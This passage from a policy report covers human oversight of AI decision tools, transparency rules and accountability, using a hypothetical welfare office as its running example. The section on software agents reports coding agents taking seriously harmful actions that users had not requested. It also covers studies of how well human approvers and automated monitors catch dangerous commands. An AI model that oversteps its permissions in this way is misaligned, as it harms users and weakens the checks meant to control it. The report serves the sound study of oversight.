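| Good tool, overseers who reject at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first office catches every error, the second lets through 45 errors in every 100 outputs, and the overseers in the third achieve nothing. Nobody could distinguish the three offices by their override rates. A change in the rate is also ambiguous, since it could rise because the tool got worse or because the overseers became more alert.

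The time people spend on each case is easier to interpret, at least when it is very short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months after a computer program had marked them for rejection. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this portrayal of its process. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so such a short average can rule out individual review, but a long one doesn't prove that a review took place because the file may just have been open on the screen.

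The most favourable evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives each call about possible abuse or neglect a risk score, and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores, so they could study a real system with known errors, which is rare in field research. In their 2020 study, they found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, though they did not correct every error.

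Even in this study, the researchers knew only that a score was miscalculated, not whether the child was in danger. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and recalculating it would not show whether staff noticed that the prediction was bad.

Surveys of employers are weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey of UK organisations that use AI. Of the respondents, 84% reported checking the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO concludes that practices vary widely and that human involvement is inconsistent. The survey covers all uses of AI, including many that do not affect decisions about people. The organisations also reported on their own checking, and a bank and a small recruiter can mean different things by "significant".

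The welfare office could test its caseworkers during their daily work by adding 100 fictitious applications with wrong flags to their queue over several months and counting how many they clear. If they cleared 30, the office could be fairly confident that the true rate at which they clear wrong flags was between about 21% and 39%. It would also need some fictitious applications with correct flags, because otherwise a caseworker who cleared everything would get a perfect score.

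### Overseeing software agents

Many coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, ask the user for permission before each potentially risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. When the agent instead presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of the plans.

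The 97% could mean that nearly all the commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model screens each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

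In Anthropic's figures, asking a person to approve every command in addition to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if the two sets of misses had been independent.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

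The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each command, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

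Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. In earlier Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The higher rate among experienced users might reflect complacency or what they had learned about the agent's reliability, and usage data cannot separate the two.

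Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Before an agent started, the developers restricted what it could do. They also worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran and reviewed the result. Much of their oversight therefore took place before the agent had produced anything to check.

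The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found the AI agents' code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating it as correct if it passed its automated tests. This saves time, but code can pass and still not work properly. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed. People at companies with fewer resources probably find reviewing the code harder.

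### Why the results differ

The findings differ most clearly between the radiologists, who followed wrong advice, and the recruiters and bankers, who ignored good advice. Both groups failed to tell the machine's good outputs from its bad ones. If an organisation only tries to make its overseers trust the machine less, those who had followed wrong advice could start ignoring good advice instead.

Trust probably explains some of the difference. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The recruiters and bankers had no feedback on whether the AI was any good, and those interviewed believed they were better than a machine at judging individual cases.

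Overseers' access to independent information seems to matter more. The child protection staff had information that could contradict the score, and they resisted some of the wrong scores. The recruiters and bankers had only the AI's data. The physicians had medical knowledge, but it protected them much less when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs, which matches the mammography results.

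Repetition is a third likely cause. Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, and they became much less attentive as they approved one harmless command after another. However, frequent errors do not guarantee alertness, since the radiologists also did badly when nearly a third of their cases contained an error.

These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once, including the task, the people and the machine. Only an experiment that varied one condition at a time could confirm them. Until then, the welfare office cannot safely assume that its overseers will catch errors at the rate measured in a hospital or a software company.

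The office's own caseworkers have two advantages: they can phone an applicant for evidence, and they often see wrong flags. The second would disappear if the provider improved the tool. If only one flag in 20 were wrong instead of three in four, far fewer applicants would face a wrongful delay, but caseworkers would mostly confirm correct flags and might start to confirm flags without checking them. The office would have to measure their catch rate again after every major improvement to the tool.

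## Notices, explanations and labels for users and affected people

Applicants know things about their own cases that caseworkers don't. Someone whose earnings jumped in March because of overtime could correct a wrong flag with one payslip, but only if they know that the welfare office flagged their application and why. A plan that promises "transparency" may not give them this information, because the word covers four different things.

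### Four kinds of transparency

A notice tells people that an organisation uses an AI system, before or when the system affects them. An explanation tells a person how and why the organisation reached a particular decision about them. A label marks a text, image, sound or video as made or altered by AI. Operating information tells the staff who use a system what it can do, how often it is wrong and how to read its output.

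| | Who receives it | Example | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People the system will affect, or people talking to a chatbot | The application form mentions that a tool scores every application | Ask questions, ask for a person, or go elsewhere if they can |
| Explanation | Someone who has received a decision | A letter names the earnings entry behind a flag | Correct the data or contest the decision |
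| Label | Anyone who sees the content | A caption under a video gives its origin as AI | Decide whether to treat it as a record of real events |
| Operating information | The deployer's staff | A manual gives the error rate for people with irregular earnings | Interpret a score, override it, or advise against buying the tool |

One kind of information can't replace another. Even with an excellent manual, a caseworker may never hear about the overtime, and the applicant wouldn't learn anything about the flag from reading it.

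What people need to know also depends on what they want to do. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see the factors behind the decision. Even seeing those factors may not be enough to detect discrimination. In the welfare office, people with irregular earnings are wrongly flagged at six times the rate of other applicants, yet each letter could look reasonable to the person who opens it. The pattern appears only in figures for the whole office, so the office would have to publish those as well.

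### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act spreads these duties over several articles with different starting dates.

| Provision | Who must inform whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers inform people about chatbots, AI-made content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Providers give deployers instructions for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit |
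| Article 26 | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them; employers tell workers and their representatives | 2 December 2027 for the same uses |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions based on a high-risk system's output | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the four duties in Article 50. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate content must give the output a machine-readable mark. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to systems that sort them by biometric features. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, along with AI-generated text that informs the public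 on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Further exceptions apply to law enforcement.

The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction or exposure. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gave generators already on the market in August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

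A label can be lost before the content reaches its audience. Online platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, so Article 50 does not bind them, but the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marking. It expects deployers to arrange this with their distributors, for instance by contract.

Article 50 does not help the welfare applicant, because it doesn't apply to a tool that neither interacts with applicants nor produces content for the public. Paragraph 11 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* would help, because it requires deployers to tell people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". An office could meet this duty with one sentence on a form.

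*Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to give the office using a system instructions that cover its accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it, the known risks and the human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups. A welfare office that now has only a sales brochure could use this information to ask about irregular earnings before it signs a contract. But the information would come from the provider's tests, so the office would still need to count wrong flags among its own applicants.

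Article 86 comes closest to what an applicant needs. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mainly fills the gap left by data protection law when a person makes the final decision based on a score.

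It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes how the 2026 amendments left the article's date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer could argue that no welfare tool is legally high-risk, so there is nothing to explain. A claimant could reply that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Courts don't have to accept either reading, and an applicant who needs rent money next week can hardly wait for a ruling.

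### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that heard the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because it showed her to have very good credit.

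The court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor and a list of other people's scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different standard in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either.

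The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For a welfare applicant, it might read, "If your earnings had been the same in February and March, the tool would not have flagged your application." This is short, and the applicant can easily check it against their own records. But it leaves out whether a change in earnings is a good reason to suspect anyone, and an applicant who wants to dispute this needs to know how often the signal is wrong.

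The ruling also requires that the explanation let people understand the reasons for an automated decision, because they otherwise cannot exercise their rights to give their view of it and contest it. BEUC wants the same standard applied to explanations under Article 86. It also recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain one.

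Regulators had applied a similar standard to general notices. In March 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna, whose privacy notice listed the types of data behind its automated credit decisions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that the authority also expected Klarna to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. A list of inputs such as "contact, identification and financial information" would fit almost any lender, so it cannot help customers understand why they were refused.

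### Canada and the American states

Canada's directive requires federal departments to give notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation of "how and why" afterwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's version in force before June 2025 covered systems that assist human decision-makers as well as those that replace them. The notice had to disclose that a system makes the decision "in whole or in part", so a department couldn't avoid giving notice by having a clerk approve every decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems and their impacts more transparent, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. It has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems, which is more useful to journalists and researchers than to someone whose claim was rejected.

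The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although lenders have long had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. State rules vary in what they cover:

- California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to comply from 1 January 2027. They must give notice before use, explain the logic and the result on request, and in many cases let people opt out. The rules do not bind public agencies.
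- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. New York requires such reminders for users of any age.
- California's AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool.
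- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to give people notice before a consequential decision and, after an adverse one, the main reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal. Legislators first delayed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that keeps notice and explanation but drops much of the rest. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may change again, so a deployer should check the text shortly before then.

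### Disclosure as a chain

Disclosure reduces harm only through the people who receive it, who must see the information, understand it, have some choice or remedy, and use it. If any one of these conditions fails completely, the harm is unchanged.

Suppose the welfare office writes to all 1,500 applicants with wrong flags. In this invented example, 80% read the letter, 60% of those understand which entry caused the flag, 70% of those have a payslip or other evidence, and 50% of those send it in:

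1,500 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 252 applicants

If the office then restores their payments after two weeks instead of six, each person waits four weeks less. This cuts the total wrongful delay from 9,000 weeks to 7,992, or by about 11%. That is worth the price of a letter, but it is far less than the office might expect from having "informed all applicants". Even if each share were 90%, the letter would help only 984 of the 1,500. These figures also depend on somebody opening the payslips when they arrive.

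#### Seeing and understanding

Many notices go unread. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses under which they would share their data with the US National Security Agency and hand over their first-born child as payment. A letter about a missing benefit payment will get more attention than a website's terms. This is a good reason to send information when it matters to people instead of putting it all on the application form. Some organisations never give notice, as researchers found when they looked for the notices New York City requires from employers.

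It is harder to test whether people understand what they are told, and organisations rarely try. The Dun & Bradstreet customer read what the company sent her, and it gave her a wrong idea of her credit rating. The welfare office could show a draft letter to 20 applicants and ask each one which entry caused the flag and what they would do next. If eight couldn't answer, fixing the wording at that stage would be cheaper than fixing it after 2,000 letters had gone out.

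#### Having a choice and using it

People can react strongly to disclosure when they have a choice. In a field experiment in China, Luo and colleagues (2019, *Machines vs. Humans*) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who were free to hang up. A chatbot that did not reveal its identity sold as well as proficient human staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

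Every link worked in this case, but the customers may not have been better off. If the offer was good, some of them missed it because they were prejudiced against machines. The result also explains why a company might prefer an inconspicuous notice.

Welfare applicants cannot go elsewhere, so telling them on the form that "we use an automated tool" gives them no choice to make. California's opt-out right gives people a choice for some decisions, and a right to contest would give them a remedy, but many people who could appeal never do. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information looks like a remedy but protects nobody.

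### Labels and belief

Labels on AI-made content need fewer steps to work, since the audience only has to notice the label and adjust its beliefs. Wittenberg and colleagues, in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. All of them reduced belief in the claim that the image supported. Labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post.

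All of those images were misleading, so greater disbelief was an improvement. The results are less welcome when some of the content is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether or not it was true and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". People seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision, so a label that described what the AI had done might have caused less damage.

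Labeling a message as AI-written does not appear to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change the size of the shift, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

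These findings are compatible. A photograph loses its value as evidence that something happened if a machine made it up, but the strength of an argument for paying student athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. Article 50's label may therefore help people deal with fake photographs while doing little about mass-produced political persuasion, one of the risks the European Commission says the label is meant to address.

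Warning viewers that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), participants watched a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt. A label is therefore poor protection for the person shown, compared with removing the video.

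### Explanations and reliance

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to users. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model explained its answers, participants relied more on both correct and incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions helped because participants could notice them without knowing the subject. The benefit of sources is less certain, because sources that seemed to support a wrong answer misled physicians in the skin disease study.

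*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check, as on difficult mazes, but not on easy mazes, where checking already took little effort. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it.

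By this reasoning, an explanation may help an affected person more than it helps an overseer. A caseworker who reads "earnings rose sharply in March" has to find out whether the rise was real, while the applicant already knows. Studies of mazes or factual questions can't establish how many applicants would spot an error in their own file, but checking would take them very little effort.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

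The three-hour reminders in California and New York address a different harm, in which lonely or young users become attached to a chatbot and rely on it too much. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) point out that people can become attached to a companion even when they know it is a machine. They dispute what legislators seem to have assumed, that these users forget what they are talking to. Some users confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't gossip or judge. A reminder would not weaken that motive, and it could distress an isolated person by emphasizing that the companion can never be there in person.

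This argument rests on related research, and direct evidence on reminders every few hours is scarce. The nearest experiments concern single disclosures. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that people who described a difficult situation felt more heard after an AI-written reply than after a human one, but less heard if they believed the reply came from AI. So disclosure can take away some comfort. Operators could vary the interval between reminders and record how users fare, to find out whether the fifth reminder in an evening takes away more comfort or whether users have stopped reading the reminders by then.

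### When honesty costs trust

People who disclose that they used AI can lose trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, job applicants, designers and others. In one, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less than one who disclosed nothing. Adding that a person had checked the work did not remove the loss of trust. An office that discloses its AI use might therefore be trusted less than one that hides it, and anyone who knew this would have a reason not to disclose.

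Lower trust after a disclosure may be correct. The welfare tool is wrong about three of every four people it flags, and applicants who trusted it less would be more likely to send in their payslips. A disclosure should bring trust closer to what the system deserves, and measuring only whether trust fell doesn't show whether the disclosure achieved this. Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed the use of AI, so hiding it makes sense only for those who are confident that nobody will expose it.

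The other reply is that an office owes people this information whatever effect it has. A patient has a right to know about a diagnosis even if nothing can be done about it, and a person who loses six weeks' income because of a computer program has at least as good a claim to know the cause. The European Commission includes personal autonomy and human dignity among the aims of Article 50, along with preventing fraud and deception. On this view, the fact that only 252 of 1,500 applicants managed to use the letter would not be an objection.

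This reply is persuasive for notices and explanations, but it changes what can be claimed for them in a mitigation plan. If the office sends the letter because it has a duty to, the plan should list the letter as a duty and attribute shorter delays to it only after the office has measured them. The argument is also weaker for repeated notices. Someone who clearly understood at the start that a chatbot is a machine has already received what they were owed, so later reminders have to be justified by their effects.

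### Rewriting the welfare office's notice

Suppose the welfare office currently prints this at the bottom of its application form:

> We may use automated tools to help process applications. Some applications need extra checks, which may affect payment times. Our privacy policy has more details.

An applicant whose payments have stopped cannot tell from this whether a tool was involved, what it found or who to call. In its draft guidance, the ICO, the British regulator, asks for much more. It wants organisations to tell people about the actual outcome in their case, separately from the general privacy notice, including the factors that contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. For a loan, this could include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. When giving the decision, the organisation should also explain how to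 challenge it.

The office could keep a short general notice on the form and send this letter on the day it stops a payment:

> On 4 May we stopped your May benefit payment while we check your application. We have not decided that you did anything wrong. A computer tool picked out your application, and no member of staff looked at it before we stopped the payment. About three in four applications that the tool picks out have no error. It picked out yours because the earnings you reported rose from €410 in February to €890 in March. If they had been about the same in both months, it would not have picked yours out. We used only the figures on your form. If the figures are right, you can send us your payslips for both months or tell us why your earnings changed. You can reply to this letter, phone 555 0142 or come to the front desk. A caseworker will answer within five working days and can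 restart your payment. If you do nothing, the check may take six weeks. If you tell us a figure is wrong, we will correct it. You can also ask for a copy of all the data we used, or contest our decision to stop the payment. A caseworker who was not involved will review it. If you tell us when you call that you may miss your rent or run out of food, we will look at your case first.

The letter follows the chain by arriving when the applicant has a reason to read it, giving two figures the applicant can check in a minute, and offering a remedy with a deadline for the office. The sentence about three in four flags will embarrass the office, but without it, applicants who assume the flag must be justified might not reply.

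It also commits the office to more than sending a letter. Allowing five working days for a reply requires enough caseworkers to read the replies, and they need authority to restart a payment. The counterfactual sentence has to be true of the tool, so the provider must be able to produce it for each flag. If the tool combined 200 signals in a complicated way, software could estimate which mattered most, but the estimate might leave out something important. Mike cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that organisations should make such high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand from the start. For the welfare office, that could mean a simpler score whose reasons fit in one paragraph. The office would have to test whether the simpler score produced more wrong flags, which would be a serious drawback even if the letter were clearer.

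The office should test the new letter before adopting it for everyone. For three months, it could send the new letter to a randomly chosen half of the flagged applicants and the old text to the rest, then compare how many weeks of payment each group lost. With about 500 flags in that time, it would see a large difference but could miss a small one.

### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

The letter could help people cheat, since someone who learns that a jump in earnings triggers a flag could report the same amount every month. The risk depends on how easily people can fake the signal. If the office can compare the form with employers' reports, a false figure creates a mismatch and a new reason to check. If the form is the only source, the signal is weak even without the letter, because anyone determined to cheat could guess it. The letter gives the reason for one flag without revealing the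 threshold or the other signals, and randomly checking some unflagged applications would catch part of what the tool then misses. Police and fraud investigators have a stronger case for secrecy when they deal with organised groups that submit many claims and compare the results.

Sometimes a change in behaviour is welcome. If a lender explains that an unpaid bill lowered a customer's score and the customer pays the bill, the score improves for a good reason.

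When the welfare office wants to explain a flag, it may find that the provider treats the model's signals as trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a business secret. A company that relies on secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This prevents a flat refusal, but it is slow, and Mike notes that partial disclosure may leave people unable to check the result for bias or error. An office can avoid most of this trouble with a contract that requires the provider to supply reasons the office may pass on to applicants.

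Privacy can limit explanations too, because the data behind a decision may concern other people. The expert in the Austrian case wanted the customer to see other people's scores so that she could check her own. The Court applied the same procedure to such data as to trade secrets, which means a regulator or judge sees it first. If a welfare office flagged a case because of a former partner's statement or a neighbour's tip, naming the source could put that person in danger. The office can usually give the disputed fact, such as "we have information that another adult lives with you", without disclosing who supplied it. A letter could also reveal one person's earnings to someone who shares the letterbox and isn't supposed to know them, so applicants should be able to choose how the office contacts them.

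## Accountability: named roles, records and outside review

In its new letter, the welfare office promises applicants an answer within five working days. If no answer comes and a family misses a rent payment, the family can complain. But the office is more likely to change if a particular person has to explain why no answer came to someone with power over the office.

### What accountability means

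In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountable" as loose praise for well-run organisations.

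The welfare office's plan limits wrongful delay to 75 weeks a month. If the figure reached 200, the city council could summon the head of payments, ask why, reject the explanation and suspend the tool. The head of payments is the actor and the council is the forum. If the office only put the figure on its website, nobody would have to answer questions about it.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can usually only recommend a change, but parliament can then pressure the minister. Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because an actor who faces none is only supplying information.

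Transparency gives a forum the information it needs, but it doesn't assign anyone to examine it. Responsibility is a duty to do something. A caseworker is responsible for answering letters even if nobody checks. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss or pay a penalty, and it can exist without accountability. For example, the office's insurer could pay for a lost tenancy without anyone explaining how it happened. Conversely, the council could dismiss a manager who isn't liable to the family.

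Accountability also differs from consultation, which takes place before a decision. Accountability concerns what the actor has already done, although officials who expect to be questioned later may take more care when they act.

### When everyone followed instructions

Suppose the office now has a caseworker review each flag for five minutes before a payment is stopped. Its guidance tells caseworkers to confirm a flag if the applicant's earnings have risen by more than half in a month. One applicant's earnings have more than doubled because of overtime, so the caseworker confirms the flag. Everyone involved has followed instructions, but the payment stops for six weeks and the applicant loses their flat.

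| | Instruction | What they could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Meet the overall accuracy target in the contract | Test the tool on people with irregular earnings and report the result |
| Office managers | Reduce overpayments without hiring more staff | Keep paying applicants during investigations |
| Caseworker | Apply the guidance and finish each file in five minutes | Phone the applicant for a payslip and miss the daily target |

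It can be hard to find out who contributed what to an organisation's actions. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids a search for the individuals responsible but may mean that none of them faces consequences. It can begin with the head of the organisation, who answers to outsiders and then questions subordinates. It can hold every member to account for everything, though Bovens considers this suitable only in special cases such as cabinets, because it treats a junior statistician like the director who ordered a fraud. Or it can judge individuals by their own contributions, as a medical tribunal does with doctors.

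Bovens finds individual accountability the most adequate morally, but it works badly if the forum can see only one person's contribution. The confirmed flag shows the caseworker's name and a time stamp, but not the budget meeting that produced the five-minute limit. If the provider left out a test, it may have no record of the omission. An inquiry that starts with the applicant's file will therefore reach the caseworker first and may stop there. Managers often run the inquiry and have little reason to take it further. Detroit's police chief likewise blamed the investigators for the wrongful facial recognition arrest.

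It would be fairer to ask what each party knew and could have changed. By this test the managers have the most to explain, because they chose the time limit and the rule that stops payments. The provider should explain why it didn't test the tool on people with irregular earnings. The caseworker would have more to explain if there had been a payslip in the file. Whatever the forum concludes about individuals, the office as a whole should answer to the applicant, who can't find out who made the decisive mistake.

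### Dividing duties between provider and deployer

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is responsible for a system's design and the deployer for its use. However, Article 25 gives a deployer the provider's duties if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A welfare office whose staff retrained the tool might therefore be responsible for its design as well.

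New York City's law on hiring tools puts all the duties on employers, although most of them lease the tools from software vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, explains that the city has authority over local employers but not over vendors based elsewhere. The employer must have the tool audited, yet neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of the model.

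### Working parts of a plan

A mitigation plan can prevent some of these problems by settling in advance who will have to explain what. The plan should assign each measure to a post as well as a person. Bovens observes that officials often leave before their rules take effect or before anyone notices that the rules have failed. If the head of payments leaves, for example, the plan should make the successor the owner from that day and require a written handover of any problems.

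The person who approves the system before launch should be able to refuse. A project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date would find it hard to refuse. The office could give the decision to an official outside the project and record what happens after a refusal. If the project team can ask a more senior manager to overrule a refusal, that manager has the final say and should sign the approval.

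Logs should let an investigator reconstruct a decision. For the evicted applicant, a log that records only "flag confirmed, 10:42" would lead straight to the caseworker. A useful log would also include:

- the data the tool used, as they stood that day
- the version of the tool, its score and the main reasons for the score
- what the caseworker's screen showed, and how long the file was open
- the guidance and time limit in force, and who had approved them

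With these records, an investigator could run the same case through the same version of the tool and see that the guidance left the caseworker little choice. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That could be too short for an applicant who gets legal advice only after an eviction. Longer storage also carries risks, because the logs contain sensitive data about applicants, and managers could use them to monitor their staff minute by minute.

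The office can get much of what it needs from the provider only if the contract requires it. Besides the reasons for each flag, it could require error rates for each group of applicants, notice before any update and access for outside reviewers. It should also let the office keep the logs after the contract ends.

Publishing the plan and its results lets councillors, journalists and claimants' groups ask better questions. But few of them can examine a model, so some plans also include a review by outside experts.

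### Peer review in Canada

Canadian federal departments must have experts review automated decision systems at impact Levels II to IV. Levels II and III require at least one expert and one report, while Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) describes the process and strongly recommends using several experts in every case, so that the review covers both technical and ethical questions.

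Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, although a department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. They can come from government, universities, civil society or companies, and must be able to get security clearance.

Reviewers also have to disclose conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system, ties to the department and payment for the review. Payment does not disqualify a reviewer, but the department should document it and, where possible, pay the reviewer's institution. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and cautions against two departments reviewing each other's systems. If the parties cannot resolve a conflict of interest, they have to end the review agreement.

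The department should allow one to three months for the review and hand over documents on the model, the data, bias tests, staff training and how clients can challenge a decision. It should also point out known weaknesses, such as biased training data.

The reviewer begins with the department's answers to the impact questionnaire, because those answers determine the impact level, which in turn determines the other requirements. If the welfare tool had dropped to Level II because of its 62nd mitigation point, the reviewer could ask for evidence of the measure behind that point. If an answer is wrong, the review should pause until the department has dealt with it. The reviewer then assesses fairness, data quality, privacy, security and readiness for use, but need not repeat the department's tests. The reviewer's report lists minor issues and major ones, which often require substantial changes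 before launch.

The department writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the report and the response before launch. The department must publish the report in English and French before the system goes into use. It may publish a plain-language summary instead if it justifies this on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property. The guide encourages departments to publish their response but does not require it.

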